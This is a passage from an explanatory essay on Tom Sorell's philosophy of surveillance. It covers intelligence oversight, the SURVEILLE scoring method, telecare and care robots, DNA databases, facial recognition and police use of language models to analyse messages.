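Sorell can keep his contrast with the Stasi by treating domination as a matter of degree. On that view, most Americans were subject to a slight and remote power, and East Germans to a severe and constant one. But he would have to give up the claim that most Americans were not dominated at all.

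### Why legislators could not check the NSA

In a part of the 2018 chapter adapted from work with John Guelke, Sorell distinguishes operational secrecy from programme secrecy. Police cannot announce which telephone they are tapping, so he accepts secrecy about particular operations, especially if officials brief security-cleared legislators beforehand or publish some details afterwards. He objects to keeping the existence and workings of whole programmes from the legislators who are supposed to oversee them.

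The US Senate Intelligence Committee should be well placed to oversee surveillance. Its 15 members come from both parties, can compel witnesses to appear and can employ lawyers. Yet in 2008 the committee voted on a law that replaced court approval of individual targets with approval of the NSA's overall system. Very few members had been fully briefed on the warrantless wiretapping that preceded it. Senator Russ Feingold, who had been, warned his colleagues that they would regret the law. Scheinin and Sorell add that senators with security clearance did not get proper answers even when they questioned the head of the NSA directly.

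Sorell concludes that the reasons for hiding a programme from the public do not apply to these senators. This is convincing, but his own evidence, much of it from the political scientist Amy Zegart, suggests that access would not be enough. Only 2 of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had worked in intelligence. A former committee chairman estimated that learning the basics takes half of an eight-year term, and most senators leave the committee within four years. Voters seldom reward the effort. Members entitled to see classified budgets must go to a secure site to read them, and only about half do.

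Expert help would address part of this problem. Anderson's only recommendation was a panel of independent academics and industry experts to advise Britain's surveillance regulator on changing technology and on how the agencies could intrude less. Such a panel can supply technical knowledge that legislators lack, but it doesn't have their democratic authority.

### How SURVEILLE scored the risks

SURVEILLE tried to bring these considerations together in a form that police and policymakers could use. Its lawyers gave each use of a technology an intrusion score, adapting a formula by the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

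**intrusion score = weight of the right × depth of the intrusion × reliability**

The weight of the right and the depth of the intrusion are each scored 1, 2 or 4. Reliability is scored 1 if clear case law supports the assessment, 3/4 if it rests on agreement among the project's legal experts, and 1/2 if it is a layperson's opinion. If a judge has authorised the surveillance, the result falls by a quarter. Engineers separately scored usability out of 10, with one point for each test that a technology passed, such as giving accurate results, costing less than €50,000 or recording only the intended target. The philosophers rated the risks of intrusion, error and damaged trust green, amber or red.

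For a bug in a suspect's home, Guelke and colleagues report a usability score of 8. The right to privacy has its greatest weight in the home, the intrusion is severe and the case law is clear, so the intrusion score is 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. A judge's approval lowers it only to 12. Since usability cannot exceed 10, the lawyers conclude that no security benefit could justify the bug. The philosophers also rate the intrusion as severe, but think the police may plant the bug if there is good evidence that the suspect is using his home to plan a threat to life. The scoring system cannot allow for that exception, because usability is capped at 10 however many lives are at stake.

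The reliability factor makes a technology appear less intrusive when the courts have decided less about it, which is a weakness in a method for judging new technologies. Tracking a mobile phone's location scores 2 for the weight of the right, 4 for depth and 3/4 for reliability, which multiply to 6, just below its usability score of 7. With settled case law, the same tracking would score 8 and exceed its usability score. In this case the ethical assessment compensated, and the project still classed the tracking as highly suspect.

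The project assessed 35 uses of surveillance across three fictional scenarios. Scheinin and Sorell report the totals, and the examples here come from the drug and firearm investigation.

| Outcome | Uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | 16 | Open use of cameras in a public place |
| Suspect | 3 | Covert photography in a public place |
| Highly suspect | 7 | Bug in a suspect's car |
| Impermissible | 9 | Bug in a suspect's home |

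Most methods passed in the urban security scenario, but in the terrorism scenario SURVEILLE (2014) found only the two non-technological methods justified. Three kinds of electronic surveillance in that scenario had modest usability and the highest possible intrusion score. Scheinin and Sorell concluded that electronic mass surveillance "fails drastically".

Anderson gives little weight to the usability part of that verdict. His team had seen classified evidence of what bulk powers achieve, whereas SURVEILLE's scores were based on what the project itself called "educated guesswork".

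Sorell also came to doubt SURVEILLE's intrusion scores. In a later presentation, *Surveillance Technologies*, he complains that the method "(over-)emphasizes privacy violations", and gives bulk collection as his example. He lists the genuine issues there as secrecy, the difficulty of democratic oversight and of monitoring stored data, and the risk of losing that data. The formula does neglect these. It takes account of oversight only by reducing the score when a judge has given approval, so a programme hidden from the legislature can receive the same score as one that the legislature has debated and approved. If Anderson is right about the usability scores and Sorell about the intrusion scores, SURVEILLE's numbers do little to show that bulk collection is wrong, and the case against it has to rest mainly on error and the lack of oversight.

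## Home sensors, care robots and data-driven monitoring

Sorell developed his account for cases where the watchers are looking for wrongdoing. Home monitoring is meant to help the person being monitored, and he has written about it mainly with the medical ethicist Heather Draper. In *Telecare, surveillance, and the welfare state*, Sorell and Draper (2012) defend home monitoring against the charge that it extends the surveillance state into old people's bedrooms.

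### Telecare and "Big Brother"

Telecare is remote monitoring that helps vulnerable people live in their own homes. Tags and sensors send information about where people are and how they use the house to an outside hub, which can send help in an emergency. A sensor may register a fall, a wet bed, an unusually long stay in the bathroom or a front door left open at night. British users sometimes complain of a "Big Brother", and the comparison has some basis, because a person with dementia who tends to wander may wear the same kind of tag as a terrorist suspect under house arrest.

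Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, reply that telecare and state security surveillance have different purposes. State security surveillance gathers evidence for the sake of the public or the state, and can lead to prison. Telecare is for the benefit of the person it monitors, enters Western homes only with consent, and leads to a rescue or medical help.

On Sorell's account, consent makes a great difference to the ethics of monitoring. Police cannot ask a suspect's permission to bug his kitchen, so they need a serious crime to justify doing it. A woman who accepts a fall sensor gives up some privacy, but nobody intrudes on her, because intrusion is by definition unpermitted. Mistakes also do less harm when the purpose is care, since a false alarm leads to an unnecessary ambulance rather than an arrest.

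But someone whose dementia makes her wander may be unable to consent, and her visitors may never have been asked. People can also be pressured into consenting. When Sorell and Draper later asked carers about a man who refused fall alerts, one professional imagined telling him that without them "we can't support you staying at home". In such cases the defence depends almost entirely on the caring purpose, but telecare is also meant to save public money.

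Sorell and Draper think isolation is a more serious objection to telecare than intrusion. If a sensor shows that a man is up and about, his council may stop sending someone to check on him, and that visit may have been his only conversation of the day. They believe providers can organise telecare to improve privacy and independence, but that isolation may be harder to put right. Video calls help somewhat. In another paper, *Telecare, remote monitoring and care*, they also warn of function creep. Carers who receive more information may use it in ways that undermine the independence it was meant to protect.

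### What the critics have found

Critics have some evidence that the feeling of being watched matters more than this defence allows. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* (Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 qualitative studies of older people's views, most of them found in a March 2022 database search. Wearable devices and home sensors often helped people stay in their own communities, but they also worried about control, surveillance and the security of their data.

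Huang (2026), in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, ran an experiment with 233 participants. Those who read about a care system that intervened more heavily expected to feel more watched, more often overruled and less in charge of their lives. A survey of 298 people in communities with such systems showed the same pattern. Participants who were better with digital technology were less likely to feel that the system was making their decisions, but not significantly less likely to feel watched. This complicates a defence based on informed consent, because it suggests that understanding a sensor does not make people feel less watched. However, Huang measured feelings, and a sensor can keep people out of a care home even if they feel less autonomous.

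Monitoring may also change how people behave. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring*, a policy analysis of the American public health insurance programme, reports that home monitoring has been compared to life in an institution, because in both, carers step in whenever someone departs from routine. People may then stick to their routines to avoid a call. *Ethical implications of home telecare for older people* (2013) recommends that users and carers keep taking part in decisions about a system after it is installed. Sorell and Draper could easily accept this, since a person who agrees to a door sensor may hate it a few months later.

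### A robot that answers to its user

The 2014 paper came out of ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot as a companion for frail older people who live alone and are mentally competent. The robot can fetch things, give reminders, connect video calls and register a fall. Sorell and Draper want its design to promote six values:

- Autonomy is being able to set one's own goals and choose the means to them.
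- Independence is being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources.
- Enablement is having access to the means of realising one's choices.
- Safety is being able readily to avoid pain or harm.
- Privacy is being able to pursue one's goals unobserved.
- Social connectedness is regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

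Autonomy normally comes before safety, because older people are adults too, and nobody would stop a forgetful or clumsy forty-year-old from taking risks. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her switch off its reminders. But safety comes first when the likely harm is grave. A robot should refuse a user's request to be dropped over a balcony, even if the request is rational, because the robot cannot tell whether it is.

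Privacy supports autonomy because people who are unobserved can find out their limits and plan around them. Sorell and Draper therefore hold that a robot should not normally report on its user to outsiders. If a bath overflows, the robot may turn off the water, but it should then ask the user what to do next. They prefer sensors that alert the householder rather than a hub, so that a competent person can decide whether her own fall is an emergency. Relatives who want to know more have to justify it. They also accept that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes, but they do not say exactly when.

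Sorell and Draper put this question to potential users in a study published in 2017. With their project partners, they ran 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK with 123 older people, family carers and professional carers. The groups discussed four stories designed to bring the values into conflict. In one, Louis often falls but refuses to let his robot tell his daughters-in-law about the falls, and he uses it to gamble online. In another, a robot urges Maria to move about and take her medicine, and records whether she does.

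Participants generally prioritised autonomy, but many made an exception for serious falls. The prevailing view in every group was that the robot should call for help if Louis could not get up, whatever he had told it. They would let him choose whom it called and, within limits, how long it waited before calling. They were more willing to let doctors see health records than to let families see them. Some professional carers feared that the robot would spy on them too.

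Sorell and Draper concluded that safety might matter more than they had thought. They proposed making an agreement with each user before the robot arrives. It would let the user veto sharing data with particular people and perhaps pause the monitoring. The study is stronger evidence for the exception for falls than for their six values. They had written the stories around those values, so participants were likely to mention them, but nothing in the stories required participants to overrule Louis.

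Sorell and Draper also suggest that a robot may invade privacy less than a human carer, because it isn't nosy and doesn't judge anyone. This repeats Sorell's argument about computers without curiosity, but it is hard to reconcile with what they say in favour of companion robots. They value a robot's "presence", meaning that people near it no longer feel alone. If a robot feels like company, people may also feel inhibited around it, as they would around another person.

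Sorell and Draper return to these conflicts in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017), where they find difficulties in three of the five principles for robot design that a group of British experts, including Sorell, had drawn up at a retreat. One of the five, as set out by Boden, Bryson and colleagues in *Principles of robotics* (2017), is that designers should not deceive vulnerable users about a robot's nature as a machine. According to Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), Sorell and Draper count a design as deceptive only if it misleads people into believing that the robot is a real human or animal. Sharkey and Sharkey think this definition is too narrow. Their objection also matters for privacy. Care-O-bot could display a face that signalled "worry" or "displeasure", and a user who knows that it is a machine may still confide in it as if it cared, and forget who can read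 its records.

### DNA matching and crime prediction

In *Policing with Big Data*, Sorell defends one police use of mass data, DNA matching, and doubts another. In DNA matching, police compare a profile from a crime scene with profiles in a database. A profile is only a set of markers, mostly from stretches of DNA that do not code for genes, whereas the biological sample it comes from can reveal a person's eye colour or risk of disease. British authorities destroy most samples soon after deriving the profile.

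Sorell argues that a profile can identify someone uniquely without revealing anything private. The description "the woman who won two Nobel prizes" identified Marie Curie, but a contemporary who knew only that did not know her personally. Reading her diary would have been far more intrusive. He adds that people share much of their DNA with their relatives, so it is not private to any one of them.

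The main legal obstacle is *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), which the European Court of Human Rights decided, though Sorell's chapter attributes it to the European Court of Justice. The police had kept the DNA profiles of S, an acquitted child, and of Marper, against whom prosecutors had dropped a harassment case. The judges held that keeping such profiles indefinitely violated the right to private life. Sorell reads this as an objection to a disproportionate policy, not to the purpose of DNA databases. But the judges also held that keeping a profile interferes with private life because it can reveal who is related to whom. It can do so because families share DNA, the same fact Sorell uses to show that a profile is not private. Like a telephone record, a profile reveals little until someone compares it with others, but through comparison police can trace a man from his brother's profile,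 and could discover that a child's father is not his genetic father.

Another worry is that a large database turns everyone in it into a suspect. Sorell responds by comparing it to airport security, where staff search every passenger because that is the fairest and most thorough way to find a bomb, not because they suspect each one. He thinks a DNA database treats people even less like suspects, because a scanner checks every passenger while most DNA profiles are never examined. Only a match singles anyone out. A failure to match can also protect people, such as a known burglar whom a detective wrongly suspects of the latest break-in.

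This leads Sorell to defend, in principle, a database of the whole population. It would treat everyone alike and offset prejudice in decisions about whom to arrest. His conditions are strict:

- Very few officials have access, under tight rules.
- They use it only for the most serious crimes, or for less serious ones committed in very high volume, such as burglary.
- The criminal law is not overextended, sentences are not excessive, and suspects have the usual protections.
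- False matches are rare.

He accepts that the public would now see universal collection as treating everyone as a criminal, and he counts this against introducing it today. The last condition may also be harder to meet than it looks. If a damaged sample yields a partial profile shared by one person in a million, a search of Britain's present database of about 5 million people would produce about 5 chance matches, and a search of 65 million would produce about 65. The airport comparison also overlooks how long a database lasts after a passenger's search would have ended, and a later government may not respect the conditions.

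Sorell says much less about crime prediction, the use of software to forecast from past data where crime will happen or who will commit it. He thinks it more questionable because its algorithms can rest on doubtful assumptions and a biased choice of characteristics. His defence of DNA evidence suggests two further reasons. A DNA match starts from a trace of an actual crime, while a forecast often starts from police records, which partly reflect where officers chose to look. A failed match can also clear a suspect, but someone rated dangerous by software has no similar way to disprove the rating.

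In line with this reasoning, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has since February 2025 banned systems that use only a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will offend. It does not ban systems that help humans assess facts linked to a crime. In Britain, police are trialling or using forecasts of crime hotspots, according to SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI*. The civil liberties group Liberty says in *Demand Limits on Police AI* that police also use algorithms to predict who will offend. On Sorell's principles, sending an extra patrol to a street needs much less justification than singling out a resident.

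### Face recognition in the street

Live face recognition, which Sorell's chapter does not discuss, is a form of matching. Software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone it flags. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London. The pilot led to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The force plans to use such cameras in the West End.

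On Sorell's account, the cameras intrude only slightly on most passers-by, much as number-plate cameras do, because a face in the street lies outside the body, the home and the mind as he defines them. Errors also seem to be rare. The force scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and counted ten false alerts. Eight concerned Black people, which is worrying even though ten cases are too few to measure bias well. One false alert can still do harm, and opponents of the cameras cite a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match.

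The purpose of live recognition is harder to justify than that of airport searches. Airports search everyone because a single bomb could kill hundreds of people, and few people on an ordinary watchlist pose that kind of danger. The EU's AI Act broadly reflects this difference by allowing police to use live recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes, and normally only with prior authorisation.

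The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes official plans to extend live facial recognition in the UK beyond crime to administrative immigration enforcement. A campaigner for the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, warns that incorrect records could cause the system to flag people wrongly. Even a perfectly accurate camera would not prevent this, because the mistake would already be on the watchlist. Sorell's account gives little support to this use, since overstaying a visa does not in itself threaten anyone's vital interests.

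His demand for democratic control also supports the argument of campaigners who want the police to wait for legislation. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the official who oversees biometrics supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

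### Does a language model inspect what it reads?

Sorell's claim that computers lack curiosity was about programs that search for links between telephone numbers. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can process what messages say. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that tools under development with the technology company Palantir will let British investigators use AI to analyse data from mobile phones. A model that can summarise ten thousand messages from a phone can also report which of the owner's friends is ill, having an affair or having religious doubts.

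Under Sorell's 2021 definition, privacy is lost when someone learns, understands and remembers sensitive information. If "someone" has to be a person, a model's analysis causes no loss of privacy until a human reads the output. But his comparison of stored records with unmarked examination scripts suggests that privacy can be lost before then. If a teacher runs the scripts through a program that grades every one, she can no longer call them unmarked, even if she has not looked at the grades.

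One could reasonably extend Sorell's account by saying that a model inspects a message when it produces a judgment about the contents that somebody else can act on, whether or not the model is curious or conscious. On this view, a spam filter seems harmless because it judges messages only for the person who receives them. The view also removes one of Sorell's reassurances about bulk collection, that the volume of records protects most people, because volume protects them only while reading the records takes a lot of effort.

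Inspection by a model can be less intrusive than inspection by a person. If detectives ask a model only whether a phone contains messages about buying a gun, they may read six messages and never see the suspect's quarrels with his wife. If they ask for a character sketch of everyone he knows, they intrude more deeply than any officer taking notes by hand could. The depth of the intrusion therefore depends on the question and on who receives the answer. Error is a separate problem. A summary can present a joke as a threat and omit the words that would show it was a joke, so investigators should have to read the original messages before they act.

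### Three devices compared

Sorell's account can also be applied to devices in the home, though the verdicts below are not his own. "Error" here includes mistakes about people whom nobody suspects of a crime. The verdicts assume that the user has agreed to the device.

| Device | Intrusion | Error | Chilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall sensor that alerts a hub | Slight: it reports an event, not a scene | A false alarm, or a fall it misses | Slight, though users may avoid unusual movements |
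| Camera robot that reports to relatives | Severe if it shows the body or private visits | Relatives misread what they see | Strong, especially on whom the user invites |
| Assistant that summarises conversations | Slight if only the user reads the summaries, severe for visitors who do not know | A joke or a confidence comes out wrong | Strong, because it records speech |

The camera robot is the most intrusive because relatives, unlike strangers at a hub, have a personal interest in what they see. Sorell and Draper mention families who suspect that an older person's new companion is after the money. A camera would let them watch a friendship that a competent adult is entitled to pursue. The case for cameras is stronger where someone has dementia. *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* reports that workshop participants supported them with significant reservations about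 privacy, but the workshops consulted people involved in care, who are not the ones on camera.

The assistant is the hardest of the three to make acceptable by consent, because a user who agrees to have her own words summarised cannot agree on behalf of the friend who has come to tell her about a divorce. The robot is easier to fix, because it would intrude little more than the fall sensor does if it processed its images itself, stored none of them and called for help only when its user failed to get up.
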